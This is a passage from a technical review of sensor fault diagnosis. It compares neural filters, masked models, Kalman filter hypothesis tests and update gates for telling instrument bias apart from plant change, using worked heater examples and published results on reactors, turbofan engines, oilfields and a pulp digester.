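Another design, from Ghanipoor, Murguia and colleagues (2025) in *Data-Driven Sensor Fault Diagnosis with Proven Guarantees*, uses a separate recurrent neural network, or filter, for each sensor. Recurrent networks carry information from one time step to the next. Each filter receives the plant's known inputs and all the sensor readings, and the output of filter i, rᵢ, should equal the error in sensor i. Training requires no examples of real faults. Ghanipoor and colleagues add artificial faults to healthy recordings and train each filter to reproduce the faults in its own sensor and ignore those in the others.

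The filters belong to a class of networks whose structure enforces certain bounds for any values of the trainable weights. Let ‖·‖ be the square root of a signal's summed squares over time, and δrᵢ the change that a fault f causes in filter i's output. The bounds are

‖δrᵢ‖ ≤ √(βᵢ/qᵢ) ‖f‖ for a fault in sensor i

‖δrᵢ‖ ≤ √(γᵢ/qᵢ) ‖f‖ for faults in other sensors.

The designer chooses the three constants so that γᵢ is much smaller than qᵢ, and qᵢ is much smaller than βᵢ. If γᵢ/qᵢ = 0.0001, for example, spillover cannot exceed 1% of the fault's size.

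The bound for other sensors' faults guarantees that spillover is limited, but the bound for the filter's own sensor is an upper limit that allows a strong response without ensuring one. A filter that always outputs zero satisfies both bounds. Ghanipoor and colleagues acknowledge that they have only a necessary condition for sensitivity, and they rely on training to achieve it. Their proof also assumes that a fault changes only the faulty sensor's reading. In a feedback loop, this stops being true once the controller reacts to the false reading and moves the plant.

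They tested the filters on a simulated vehicle suspension with four sensors, using artificial faults no larger than 0.1. Over 1,000 test sets with a fault in the first sensor, the first filter estimated the fault with a root-mean-square error of 0.0080. The second filter should have stayed at zero, but its error was also 0.0080. The third and fourth filters had smaller errors, 0.0047 and 0.0041. However, the training data contained faults only in the first two sensors, so zero was always the right output for the other two filters. Every artificial fault oscillated at 0.3 to 2.5 cycles a second, so the tests did not cover slow drift.

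### Hiding a reading from its own estimate

Fu and Yan eliminate self-copying by hiding the reading the model has to estimate. During training, they replace the readings of up to a fifth of the sensors at a time with random values from each sensor's normal range, and they score the model only on those sensors. In operation, they hide each sensor's reading in turn and compare it with the model's estimate. This is a nonlinear counterpart of the PCA replacement formula.

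They tested this masked model on data from an industrial test rig. They added a bias of 1 °C to a thermometer whose readings normally spanned about 2 °C, and a bias of 0.2 bar to a pressure sensor whose readings spanned about 1.9 bar. Each score below is the probability that a faulty sample has a larger residual than a healthy one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Fault | Masked model | Autoassociative network | Forecast from past readings |
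|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer, 1 °C | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Pressure sensor, 0.2 bar | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

The masked model did best on both faults, but its score for the pressure sensor is too low for a useful alarm. Masking may not account for all of its advantage over the autoassociative network, because Fu and Yan used a Transformer that takes in 20 time steps at once for the masked model and a small three-layer network for the autoassociative one.

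A second test used readings from 12 sensors on an offshore wind turbine to calculate the loads on the blades. Biased sensors raised the mean squared error of the calculated loads to between 4 and 12 times its normal level. When the masked model's estimates replaced the faulty readings, the error stayed within about 20% of normal.

Masking does not prevent spillover, because thermometer A's false reading is still among the model's inputs when it estimates thermometer B. Haldimann, Guerriero and colleagues measured the effect on eight sensors at a petrochemical plant in *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019). They trained a recurrent network to predict all eight readings from earlier ones and scored each sensor by its share of the total prediction error. When they added an offset to one sensor's readings, a healthy sensor had the highest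 score until the offset reached about 15% of the faulty sensor's average reading.

To reduce spillover, they added a penalty to the training loss:

loss = mean squared error + λ × (average absolute entry of the predictions' covariance matrix).

The penalty discourages predictions that rise and fall together, and it lowered the threshold from 15% to about 5%. But the sensors are redundant because they move together, so the network with the penalty predicted less accurately and missed more small faults. Haldimann and colleagues therefore use an ordinary network for detection and a penalised one for isolation.

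In 100 trials with a random offset of 5% to 30% in one sensor, this pair of networks identified the right sensor 83% of the time. The ordinary network could not detect offsets of that size in one of the eight sensors, so the best possible result was about 87.5%.

When two or three sensors are faulty at once, Haldimann and colleagues first subtract the estimated bias of the highest-scoring sensor. They keep it on the list of faulty sensors if the total error falls, and then try the next. On average, 83% of the sensors that appeared on either their list or the true list appeared on both.

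### One inconsistent sensor or many

The number of inconsistent sensors is a common but fallible guide to whether an instrument is faulty or the plant has changed. The rule of thumb is that one inconsistent sensor means an instrument fault and many mean a change in the plant, because instruments usually fail one at a time while a change in the equipment usually affects several measurements. But a change in the plant can make only one sensor inconsistent, and an instrument fault can make several inconsistent.

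Suppose fouling lowers the heater's outlet temperature by 2 °C at the usual steam flow. Both thermometers correctly read 58 °C, so the scaled readings are 0 for steam and −1 for each thermometer. SPE is 0.67, the same as when thermometer A was faulty. Replacing the steam flow reading with −1 brings SPE to zero, while replacing either thermometer reading lowers it only to 0.5. The test therefore identifies the steam flow meter as faulty, although every instrument is correct and the heater has changed. The structured residuals give the same wrong answer, because A minus B is the only difference that stays near zero.

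Conversely, one faulty component can affect many readings. A thermocouple measures the temperature difference between its tip and the terminal block where its wires end, and the electronics add the block's temperature, which a separate sensor measures. If that sensor reads 2 °C low, every thermocouple connected to the block also reads about 2 °C low. These temperature readings are then inconsistent with the flow and pressure readings, although the process has not changed.

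Spillover can also make one fault look like several. When thermometer A alone reads low, the prediction errors of the heater's three sensors are 0.33, −0.67 and 0.33. Tight alarm limits would flag all three sensors. Haldimann and colleagues mention that healthy sensors may also look faulty when the equipment is sound but the plant is running at an operating point that the training data did not include.

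When many sensors look faulty, Fu and Yan advise operators to raise an alarm and investigate instead of replacing all the readings with estimates. They say the cause could be broken sensors or damaged equipment. Their advice is safer than the rule of thumb because it does not assume a cause from the number of sensors alone.

### Why these models usually stay fixed

Engineers usually train this kind of model once and then freeze it. For example, *Distributed Fault Detection in Sensor Networks using a Recurrent Neural Network* (Obst, 2009) spreads one network across many wireless sensors, trains it on normal readings, and doesn't change it afterwards. A frozen model preserves a record of how the sensors relate when they all work. But as the heater fouls, the model's error would grow and appear to come from the steam flow meter.

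Updating the model avoids this false result but can make real faults impossible to isolate. Suppose engineers keep updating the three-sensor PCA model while thermometer A drifts. If the monitor adds a component that follows the drift, the entry of C for A's own reading rises from 1/3 to 1, and the entries that link A to the other two sensors fall to zero. A's estimate then equals A's reading, and the replacement formula fails because it divides by 1 − 1 = 0. The only check left compares the steam flow meter with thermometer B, so no alarm can identify A as the faulty sensor.

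Kernel regression can hide the fault even faster, because a single stored vector may be enough. Suppose the heater's model has 500 healthy vectors and a bandwidth of 0.2, the value the Tennessee researchers used for the level sensors. Thermometer A reads one standard deviation low, and an update adds one faulty vector to the memory. The next faulty reading matches this vector exactly, so the vector gets a weight of 1. Apart from noise, every healthy vector is at least 0.82 away and has a weight of at most 0.00024, so the new vector outweighs all 500 healthy ones together. A's residual shrinks from at least 0.67 standard deviations (about 1.3 °C) to at most 0.07 (about 0.14 °C).

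Masking does not protect the model during retraining, because the model still learns to predict the false reading. If A reads 2 °C low in the new training data, the model learns to estimate the low value from the flow meter and B. When a technician later repairs A, its reading rises by 2 °C and the repaired thermometer looks faulty.

The bounds of Ghanipoor and colleagues apply to any weights, so they still hold after retraining. But their training method treats the recordings as fault-free. If a sensor has an unnoticed bias in those recordings, its filter learns to output zero while the bias is present, and the bounds allow this.

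## Estimating plant change and sensor bias as rival explanations

A frozen model of the other sensors cannot represent a change in the plant, so it attributes every mismatch to an instrument. Other methods model both causes. They fit a changed plant and a biased sensor to the same readings and compare how well each fits.

### The Kalman filter with added unknowns

Most of these methods use a Kalman filter, which combines a model's prediction with a reading according to how uncertain each one is. If the prediction x⁻ has variance p and the reading y has noise variance r, the new estimate is

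x̂ = x⁻ + K(y − x⁻), with K = p/(p + r).

If the standard deviation is 1 °C for the predicted temperature rise in the heater and 0.5 °C for the thermometer's noise, then K is 0.8 and the estimate moves four fifths of the way to the reading. The estimate's variance falls to (1 − K)p, then grows before the next reading to allow for real change in the meantime. The filter also gives the residual's expected variance, p + r, so engineers can test whether a residual is too large to be noise. For nonlinear plants, the extended Kalman filter applies the same steps to a linear approximation that it recalculates at each sample.

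Engineers estimate fouling and bias together by treating both as unknown states in y = θu + b + noise. They usually assume that each follows a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a small random step. The step size assumed in the filter determines how quickly each unknown can drift.

At a constant steam flow, these assumptions determine the diagnosis. Suppose the flow is 20 kg a minute and the thermometer settles 2 °C below the prediction. If an engineer expects fouling to change the temperature by about 1 °C and the bias to be about 0.5 °C, the assumed variances are 1 and 0.25. The filter divides the residual in the same 4:1 ratio, attributing 1.6 °C to fouling (θ = 1.92) and the rest to a bias of −0.4 °C. With the two assumptions swapped, the same readings give θ = 1.98 and a bias of −1.6 °C. More readings at that flow reduce the uncertainty in the total but do not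 change how the filter divides it.

Varying the steam flow helps, but a filter can still estimate only a limited number of unknowns at once. Bagla and colleagues therefore leave out the extra unknowns until the residuals show that something has changed, and then add only one.

### Testing one hypothesis per cause

Bagla and colleagues demonstrate their method on a simulated stirred reactor in which chemical A turns reversibly into chemical B. Sensors measure the concentration of B, the temperature and the liquid level every 0.1 minutes. They consider five possible causes of a mismatch: a change in the concentration of A in the feed, a change in the reaction's rate constant, and a bias in each of the three sensors.

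In normal operation, an extended Kalman filter runs with fixed parameters. At every sample, the method combines the three residuals e into one number, using their expected covariance S:

ε = eᵀS⁻¹e.

If nothing has changed, ε follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom and averages 3. Bagla and colleagues set the limit for ε at about 17.7, which corresponds to a significance level of 0.0005. Noise alone would exceed this limit about once in 2,000 samples, or every 3 hours and 20 minutes, so a single large value only starts a second test. That test sums ε over 40 samples, or four minutes, and confirms a fault if the total exceeds about 186, the limit at a significance level of 0.0001. Without a fault, the total averages 120.

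Once the method has confirmed a fault, it goes back to the estimate from just before the first alarm and reruns the filter through the 40 samples under each of the five hypotheses. Each run assumes that one parameter or one sensor bias jumped at the time of the alarm. An optimiser finds the size of jump that minimises

J = Σ (eᵀS⁻¹e + log|S|),

where |S| is the determinant of S. Apart from a constant, J is minus twice the logarithm of the likelihood, the probability density that the hypothesis gives to the observed readings. The hypothesis with the lowest J wins. This is a nonlinear version of the generalized likelihood ratio test that Han applied to mass balances. Restarting from before the alarm matters because the ordinary filter has spent the window adjusting its estimates to the faulty readings.

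At every sample, the method then refines its estimate of the jump's size using the latest 20 samples, until the average of 40 successive estimates no longer differs significantly from the average of the previous 40. If the method selected a parameter change as the explanation, it changes that parameter in the model. If it selected a sensor bias, it leaves the model alone and subtracts the estimated bias from the sensor's later readings. The ordinary filter then resumes with this correction.

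The comparison can be worked through on the heater. Suppose the thermometer suddenly reads 2 °C low, its noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and the steam flow is 19 kg a minute for half of a 40-reading window and 21 for the other half. The bias hypothesis predicts temperature rises of 36 and 40 °C. The best fouling hypothesis, θ = 1.9, predicts 36.1 and 39.9 °C. The expected difference in J is

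D = 40 × (0.1/0.5)² = 1.6,

and the chance that noise reverses the order is about Φ(−√D/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This comes to 26%. If the flow instead alternates between 17.5 and 22.5, the predictions differ by 0.25 °C and the chance of a wrong choice falls to 6%. At a constant flow, the two hypotheses tie.

### Simulation results and the economic optimum

In the first of two simulated runs, Bagla and colleagues changed the rate constant by about 17% and the feed concentration by 20%, each once up and once down. The method identified the right parameter all four times, although small errors remained in the estimated values. In the second run, they added a bias to each of the three sensors in turn, and the method identified the biased sensor each time.

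Seven correct diagnoses in two runs are too few to establish an error rate. The biases were also large, each 20 times the standard deviation of its sensor's noise. On the heater's thermometer, with noise of 0.5 °C, that would be an error of 10 °C.

The diagnosis matters because the optimiser uses the same model to choose the plant's operating point. Raising the reactor's feed temperature increases the concentration of B up to a peak, then reduces it. The position of the peak depends on the rate constant and the feed concentration, so the optimiser has to calculate new set points when either changes. When the peak rose in a comparison run that kept the old set points, the reactor made less B than it could have, and when the peak fell, it could no longer reach the old target.

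A biased sensor does not change the reactor's best operating point, so the method corrects the reading and leaves the set points alone. In the second run, the true concentration and level stayed close to their set points, while the raw readings settled away from them. If the method had attributed the concentration sensor's bias to a change in the rate constant, the optimiser would have moved an unchanged reactor away from its best operating point. If it had instead attributed a real change in the rate constant to sensor bias, it would have kept the old set points and added an error to an accurate reading.

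### Slow, simultaneous and closely spaced changes

Bagla and colleagues assume that changes are abrupt, occur one at a time and are well separated. The assumption that changes are abrupt is the most serious problem for an ageing plant, because fouling and sensor drift are usually gradual.

Suppose the heater's thermometer drifts low by 1 °C every 20 days. With a reading every minute and the same two tests, the method would confirm a fault when the error reached a few tenths of a degree. It would fit a jump of that size, make a correction and return to normal operation until the error had grown by as much again. If each correction covers 0.4 °C, a total drift of 2 °C leads to five separate diagnoses, each based on much weaker evidence than a single jump of 2 °C would provide:

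| Change in the thermometer's error | Chance of blaming fouling, steam flow 20 ± 1 kg a minute | Chance of blaming fouling, steam flow 20 ± 2.5 kg a minute |
|---|---|---|
| One jump of 2 °C | 26% | 6% |
| Each step of 0.4 °C | 45% | 38% |

Every wrong diagnosis changes θ, and the next comparison starts from the altered model. Comparing the two explanations over several weeks of stored data would make better use of the evidence, but each would then have to describe a gradual change. Bagla and colleagues say they are extending the method to slowly drifting parameters.

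The method can also give a wrong answer when several things change at once, because each of its five hypotheses assumes a single cause. Bagla and colleagues point to earlier work that adds hypotheses with several causes and compares them using the Akaike information criterion. A hypothesis with two adjustable sizes always fits at least as well as one with either size alone, so the criterion adds 2 to J for every fitted number. Allowing pairs of causes raises the number of hypotheses for the reactor from 5 to 15.

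A diagnosis takes at least 12 minutes, including the confirmation window and the 80 estimates needed to check the size. A second change during that time would distort the result. In the simulations, changes were at least 30 minutes apart.

The list of causes may also be incomplete. Choosing the hypothesis with the lowest J always yields one of the five, even if the true cause is a leak or a failing valve that nobody included. Engineers can guard against this by applying the chi-squared test again to the chosen hypothesis's residuals. If the residuals are still too large, that hypothesis does not explain the data adequately.

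### A bank of filters for aircraft engines

Aircraft engines pose the same problem, since their compressors and turbines wear while their sensors can develop faults. In *Evaluation of an Enhanced Bank of Kalman Filters*, Kobayashi and Simon (2004) tested all the hypotheses continuously instead of waiting for an alarm. They simulated a commercial turbofan engine with seven sensors for speeds, temperatures and pressures. They described the engine's condition with ten health parameters, an efficiency and a flow capacity for each of five components.

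Seven of Kobayashi and Simon's filters each leave out one sensor. As with structured residuals, a sensor fault disturbs every filter except the one that leaves out the faulty sensor. Each filter's misfit is the sum of its squared residuals, each divided by the sensor's noise variance. If all the misfits but one exceed their limits, the faulty sensor is the one that the remaining filter leaves out. Leaving out a sensor requires no assumption about how its error develops, so the approach could also suit drift, although they tested only constant biases.

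An eighth filter represents damaged components and faulty actuators. It uses all seven sensors and adjusts six of the ten health parameters to fit their readings. Kobayashi and Simon found that it could also fit some sensor faults by shifting these parameters, so the diagnostic system itself could mask those faults. The shifts needed to imitate a sensor fault were excessively large, while those for real component faults were generally small. They therefore added a second limit, on the size of the shifts, to rule out fits that require an implausible change in the engine.

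They tested the bank on 3,000 simulated component and actuator faults, and it misclassified none of them as sensor faults. Without the eighth filter, it misclassified 318. But the bank could identify a faulty sensor only when the bias was fairly large, between 1.6% and 6.7% of the sensor's reading at maximum power. These biases were about 3 to 19 times the standard deviation of each sensor's noise.

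The engine's controller made bias in two sensors particularly hard to diagnose. When the core-speed sensor or the compressor-inlet temperature sensor was biased, the controller moved the engine's adjustable vanes far from their usual position. The linear models were inaccurate there, and the filter bank would have misdiagnosed the bias as a component or actuator fault. Kobayashi and Simon added an unknown vane error to the filters for these two sensors, which solved the problem except for the core-speed sensor at the highest power settings.

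### The health baseline and a biased sensor

Normal wear eventually sets off false alarms in a diagnostic system designed for a new engine. To prevent this, Kobayashi and Simon (2006), in *Hybrid Kalman Filter*, combined a Kalman filter with a nonlinear on-board engine model that runs alongside the real engine. Every few flights, a separate program updates the model's health baseline, a set of values for ten health parameters. They did not estimate all ten values in flight because the engine has too few sensors, and biased sensors and model errors would make the estimates inaccurate.

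*Integration of On-Line and Off-Line Diagnostic Algorithms for Aircraft Engine Health Management* (Kobayashi and Simon, 2007) added the program that estimates the baseline. The paper simulated an engine's life as 300 points, each a few flights or days apart. With a fixed baseline, the difference between the engine and the on-board model passed its alarm limit at about the 30th point, and the filter's misfit passed its limit at about the 130th. With regular baseline updates, both stayed fairly constant throughout the engine's life. The system detected biases of 1.3 to 4.5 standard deviations in the seven engine sensors, and this range hardly changed as the engine aged.

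The errors in the estimated baseline for the fan and the low-pressure turbine grew over the engine's life, yet the alarm signals stayed low. Kobayashi and Simon suggest that the signals stayed low because the program sets the health values to make the model's outputs match the engine's, whether or not those values are correct.

The same property would let a sensor bias into the baseline. Their tests do not measure this effect, because they added each bias only after estimating the baseline from unbiased sensors. But the update equation shows what would happen. Let h be the estimated health parameters, Y the averaged sensor readings and Ŷ the model's prediction from the previous estimate. Each update is

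h ← h + L(Y − Ŷ).

The gain matrix L depends on how strongly each health parameter affects each sensor and on the assumed uncertainties. Because there are ten adjustable parameters and seven readings, some combination of health changes can normally reproduce a constant sensor bias exactly. The model is nearly linear for small errors, so in that range repeated updates move the whole bias into the baseline, much as the heater's offset correction absorbs a bias.

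Under these detection limits, the turbine-temperature sensor could read almost 3.5 standard deviations low, or about 2.6% of its full-power reading, without raising an alarm. The fan-speed sensor could read almost 4.5 standard deviations low, or about 1.1%, without raising one either. Errors this large could enter every update, and a slow enough drift might never reach the limits.

In the fan-speed results, a baseline error also hid part of a bias. The system detected a positive bias at 2.6 to 2.9 standard deviations but a negative one only at 4.4 to 4.5. Kobayashi and Simon attribute such differences to a mismatch between the baseline and the engine's true health, which partly cancels a bias in one direction. The mismatch in their test had causes other than the biased sensor, but a baseline estimated from that sensor would always err in the direction that hides the bias.

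Kobayashi and Simon's program allows each health parameter to change only in the direction expected from wear, to keep the estimates stable. This would also limit the damage, because a bias that resembles an improving engine would have difficulty entering the baseline. A bias that resembles extra wear could still enter it.

In *Aircraft engine sensor fault diagnostics using an on-line OBEM update method*, Liu, Xue and Yuan try to protect the baseline directly, while updating it during flight because volcanic ash or sand can wear an engine quickly. They use a bank of filters for a simulated turbojet. Each filter leaves out a different sensor, as in the 2004 study, and also estimates the engine's health. If the bank identifies a faulty sensor, the update uses the estimate from the filter that ignores it. This keeps out a bias large enough for the bank to detect, but a smaller one can still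 influence the baseline. The method also assumes that only one sensor is faulty and that no component has failed.

### What a second channel adds

Many engines measure each quantity through two channels, A and B. The difference between the two readings does not depend on the engine's health or on the baseline. Kobayashi and Simon (2008), in *Aircraft Engine On-Line Diagnostics Through Dual-Channel Sensor Measurements*, used this difference to detect sensor faults and used the on-board model to decide which channel was wrong. The table gives the smallest bias that the system could diagnose, in standard deviations of the sensor's noise.

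| Sensor | Sensor identified | Faulty channel identified, with the Kalman filter | Faulty channel identified, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan speed | 1.8 | 2.3–2.4 | 3.3–3.4 |
| Core speed | 1.8 | 2.9–3.2 | 5.0 |
| The other five | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Wear should not affect the results in the first column. The results for the faulty channel are a best case, because the simulated engine in this test was new and the on-board model matched it exactly.

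The second channel also helps separate component faults from sensor faults. If the channels agree but several readings differ from the model, the system diagnoses a component fault. It did so for 2,374 of 3,600 simulated component faults (66%), reported another 421 as anomalies of unknown cause, and missed the remaining 805. Most of the missed faults involved the fan, where damage is hard to observe with these seven sensors.

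A baseline that has absorbed a bias could lead the system to identify the wrong channel as faulty, although it would no longer hide the fault completely, because the two channels would still disagree. If the baseline program uses readings from channel A, and that channel slowly drifts, the on-board model drifts with it. When the difference between the channels triggers an alarm, the model matches the faulty channel, so the system identifies the healthy one as faulty.

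### Degradation, weather or attack in an oilfield

A classifier can also learn to weigh rival causes from examples. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed (2026), in *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins*, simulated four oil wells that feed a common pipe, with 15 instruments for pressure, temperature and flow. Each episode lasted 72 hours, with a reading every ten minutes. A deviation could come from a degrading instrument, from heat or dust, or from an attacker who altered the readings. Normal operation included valve changes and short shutdowns, so a change in the readings did not necessarily indicate a problem.

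Their digital twin, a model that runs alongside the equipment, checks the readings against 12 physical relations, including a mass balance and the relation between pressure and flow at each well. They fitted the twin's parameters to normal data only. A classifier built from many small decision trees uses the residuals and other features over six-hour windows to give a probability for each of four classes: normal, instrument fault, weather and attack.

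At the main simulated site, the classifier labelled 90% of the windows correctly, excluding those in which a deviation had begun but was still too small to see. F1, a stricter score, combines the share of a class's windows that the classifier finds with the share of its labels for that class that are right. F1 averaged 0.82 over the four classes, or 0.72 with the excluded windows added back. Instrument faults had the lowest score, 0.67. Across three simulated sites, the classifier recognised every window with a stuck sensor but only 48% of those with a drifting one.

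More time improved the diagnosis, especially for attacks:

| Cause | Episodes detected | Median delay | Correct cause at the alarm | Correct cause six hours later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument fault | 91% | 7.3 hours | 74% | 79% |
| Weather | 96% | 8.2 hours | 81% | 86% |
| Attack | 100% | 1.7 hours | 42% | 73% |

The physical relations provided most of the useful information. A version that used only their residuals scored as well as the full system, while one that used only the raw signals had an average F1 of 0.58.

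Aljumaily and colleagues also checked the classifier's calibration, which is how closely its probabilities match how often it is right. The average gap was 3 to 4 percentage points. Standard recalibration reduced the gap to 2 points at the main site but increased it to 4 and 6 points at the other two.

Reasonably calibrated probabilities are useful even when the most likely cause is often wrong. Aljumaily and colleagues assigned a cost to each combination of cause and response, with the highest cost for a missed attack. Acting on the most likely cause at the alarm cost an average of 8.8 units per episode, about twice as much as treating every alarm as an attack. Choosing the response with the lowest expected cost, with the option of asking an analyst, reduced the average to 3.2, or to 2.6 when they waited six hours before choosing. They made up the costs and assigned none to waiting. The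 heater's operators could likewise check the thermometer against a reference when fouling and bias are almost equally likely.

A simulation like this can compare methods when the true cause is known and show which information they depend on, but it cannot establish how accurate they would be in a real oilfield. Aljumaily and colleagues deliberately made some single-sensor faults and attacks almost identical, so part of the confusion between them comes from the simulator's design. The three sites follow the same equations, so their similar scores are not independent confirmation. In the study, "degradation" means a deteriorating instrument. The wells themselves do not age, so the main results do not test whether the method can distinguish plant drift from a sensor fault.

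Aljumaily and colleagues also tested the trained system, unchanged, on a simulated site with different wells, a warmer climate and noisier instruments. Its average F1 fell to 0.15, and it labelled every alarm an attack. After they refitted only the twin to 60 normal episodes from the new site, F1 rose to 0.83. They knew those episodes were normal because they had generated them, but engineers at a real plant would first have to check the instruments.

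## Choosing which data may update the model

Identifying a faulty sensor after an alarm does not undo what the model has already learned from that sensor. Many adaptive schemes therefore use an update gate to keep bad readings out of the model. But a sample that looks wrong may be a bad reading or the first evidence of a new normal state.

Refusing all updates avoids having to choose data but leaves the monitor useless once the plant has changed. In *Application of Dynamic Partial Least Squares to Complex Processes*, Altaf (2013) simulated a process that began to drift at sample 400 and added a step fault at sample 500. The output error of a fixed partial least squares model exceeded its limit after the drift began and stayed above it. The model therefore flagged every faulty sample, but the alarm was already on when the fault began.

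### Gates based on the size of the residual

The simplest gate rejects any sample whose residual is too large. Suppose the heater's offset correction, with a gain of 0.02 and one reading a minute, rejects readings more than 1.5 °C from the prediction. If the thermometer suddenly reads 5 °C low, the gate rejects practically every reading and the alarm stays on, as intended. But if a deposit suddenly lowers the true temperature by 5 °C, the gate also rejects the only readings that could correct the prediction, which then stays 5 °C too high indefinitely.

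Noise can let a smaller fault through the gate. Suppose the thermometer reads 2 °C low and its noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. At first the gate rejects 84% of the readings. In the other 16%, noise brings the reading within 1.5 °C of the prediction. These readings still average 1.24 °C below the prediction, so they pull the correction towards the faulty thermometer. As the residual shrinks, more readings pass. The average residual falls from 2 °C to 0.5 °C in about two and a half hours, compared with 70 minutes without a gate.

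### Excluding outliers from a pulp digester's model

Galicia, He and Wang (2012), in *A Bayesian Supervisory Approach of Outlier Detection for Recursive Soft Sensor Update*, measured the harm a gate can do. They worked with a Kamyr digester, a tall vessel that continuously cooks wood chips into pulp. Their soft sensor uses partial least squares to estimate the pulp's kappa number, which indicates how much lignin (the substance that binds wood fibres) remains. New kappa measurements update the model.

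The method flags a sample as an outlier if the squared prediction error (SPE) for either the inputs or the kappa number exceeds its limit. It doesn't use T² for this, because a sample that exceeds only the T² limit often reflects a change in how the plant is running.

To sort bad readings from process changes, their program waits for a few more samples. It compares the SPE values from the outlier onwards with the five values before it, and uses Bayes' theorem to turn them into probabilities. If the probabilities match the pattern of a disturbance lasting one to four samples, the program treats those samples as bad readings and keeps them out of the model. Otherwise, it treats them as a process change and lets them update the model.

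Galicia and colleagues first tested this on a simulated digester that switched from one type of wood to another, which changes the kappa number sharply. They also added six bad readings: one at sample 10, three in a row at sample 45 and two at sample 65. For the second test, they trained the model on 1,100 samples that an Alabama mill recorded in 2006 and ran it on 300 samples from 2010. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated kappa number.

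| Samples that update the model | Simulated digester | Mill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 405.5 | 75.3 |
| All | 1.15 | 34.9 |
| All except outliers | 120.7 | 75.3 |
| All except outliers sorted as bad readings | 0.85 | 29.4 |

Excluding all outliers made the model stale because the gate accepted only samples that fitted the current model. When the wood changed, the gate rejected the new samples, so the model stayed the same and the next samples didn't fit either. At the mill, the process had changed so much in four years that the gate rejected every new sample. The model never updated, so its error was identical to that of the fixed model.

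Most of the improvement came from updating the model at all. Sorting the outliers lowered the error by a further 26% in the simulation and 16% at the mill, compared with updating on every sample.

The mill's results also don't show what the model had adapted to. The fixed model's average error was 7.3 units, and the square of that, 53.3, accounts for 71% of its mean squared error, so most of the mismatch was a constant offset. Four years of changes to the wood and the equipment could explain the offset, but so could a bias in the kappa measurements. The sorted updates reduced the average error to 0.75 units, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because Galicia and colleagues judged the model against the same measurements they used to update it.

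### When the bad readings last

The sorting rule assumes that bad readings are brief and process changes last, but many sensor faults also last. A bias, a wrong gain or a stuck reading usually persists until a technician repairs the instrument. The table applies the rule to the heater, with one reading a minute.

| Event | How the rule treats it | Actual cause |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical spike lasting 1 minute | Bad reading | Sensor |
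| Slug of cold liquid lasting 3 minutes | Bad reading | Process |
| Sudden, lasting loss of heating surface | Process change | Process |
| Sudden, lasting thermometer bias | Process change | Sensor |
| Slow thermometer drift | May never flag an outlier | Sensor |

If the thermometer suddenly reads 5 °C low, the rule keeps the first few readings out of the model. Once the bias has lasted longer than the four-sample pattern, the rule treats it as a process change and the model learns it. In this case the rule does more harm than the simple gate, which would have kept the alarm on.

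A longer wait does not solve the problem. If the rule allowed bad readings to last for 400 minutes, it would delay learning from both a broken thermometer and a real change by almost seven hours.

The adaptive method of Zhao and colleagues, described earlier, instead classifies a sudden, lasting change as a fault. Each rule can suit the process it was designed for. A digester's wood supply, for example, can change abruptly. But the speed and duration of a change are not enough to tell whether the plant or the sensor caused it.

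### Stopping updates while the error is large

In *Detecting Sensor Faults for a Chemical Reactor Rig via Adaptive Neural Network Model*, Yu and Yu (2005) made the gate on model updates part of the fault detector. Their model is a radial basis function network, in which each hidden unit responds most strongly to inputs near a particular point. It updates online to follow changes in the reactor, and two error indices stop the updates when the error becomes too large. A threshold separates the effect of a fault from ordinary model error. They simulated three sensor faults on a laboratory reactor with three inputs and three outputs, and reported that the method was effective.

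The network predicts several steps ahead, and the residual is the later measurement minus the prediction. The heater example shows how predicting further ahead can help reveal a faulty sensor. Suppose the heater's temperature rise responds slowly, so that each minute's value is 0.9 times the previous one plus 0.1 times the value that the steam flow would eventually produce. If the thermometer has read 2 °C low for some time, a prediction one minute ahead starts from a false reading and is 1.8 °C too low. The later measurement is 2 °C too low, so the residual is only −0.2 °C. A prediction ten minutes ahead depends less on the starting value and more on the steam flow, so the residual is −1.3 °C.

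Stopping the updates protects the network from a fault that produces a large error, but a sudden change in the plant can produce one just as large. If the updates then stay off, the model becomes outdated, as the digester model did when it excluded every outlier. A drift slow enough to keep both indices low would still enter the model.

Altaf developed an adaptive model designed to distinguish isolated outliers from process faults. On data from an ammonia reactor, it greatly reduced false alarms but detected the fault for only part of its duration, possibly because the model had begun to adapt to the fault before it ended.

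### Adapting to control inputs and not to sensor readings

Machine-learning researchers use the term test-time adaptation for updating a deployed model with the unlabelled data it receives in operation. Nobody has marked these data as normal or faulty, so the methods need a way to avoid learning from faults.

One approach restricts which variables the model can learn from, instead of judging each sample. In *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions*, Sun and Fink (2025) do this with TARD, the neural detector mentioned earlier. They divide the data into control variables, which set the operating conditions, and sensor measurements, which show how the equipment responds. They train an autoencoder (an autoassociative network) on healthy data and freeze it. A much smaller network then adds a correction, computed only from the control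 variables, to the autoencoder's estimates.

Sun and Fink train the small network on a limited set of healthy samples from the new operating conditions. Afterwards, one of its layers keeps adjusting to the mean and spread of each incoming batch. Because the sensor measurements do not enter this network, a sensor that fails later cannot directly change the correction.

The method was tested on two experimental facilities that carry mixtures of liquid and gas. The table gives the F1 scores for one of the facilities. The comparison method, adaptive batch normalization, adjusts to all the incoming data, including the sensor measurements.

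| Fault | No adaptation | Adapts to all data | Adapts to control variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air leak | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Air blockage | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Diverted flow | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

For the air leak, adapting to all the data worked worse than not adapting. This is consistent with masking, although the scores alone do not prove it. For the diverted flow, even adapting to all the data worked much better than keeping the model fixed.

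All the faults in both facilities were process faults such as leaks and blockages, so the tests do not show how the method handles a faulty sensor. On the heater, the steam flow would be the control variable and the outlet temperature the sensor measurement. The small network could not learn either thermometer drift or fouling from the temperature readings. The same restriction that helps the method resist masking also prevents it from following equipment changes that do not show up in the control variables.

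The two groups are also not fully separate. Sun and Fink include measured air and water flows among their control variables, so a faulty flow meter could affect the correction. In a feedback loop, even a thermometer fault can reach the control variables, because the controller responds by changing the steam flow, and the small network receives the new flow as a new operating condition.

### Selecting reliable samples

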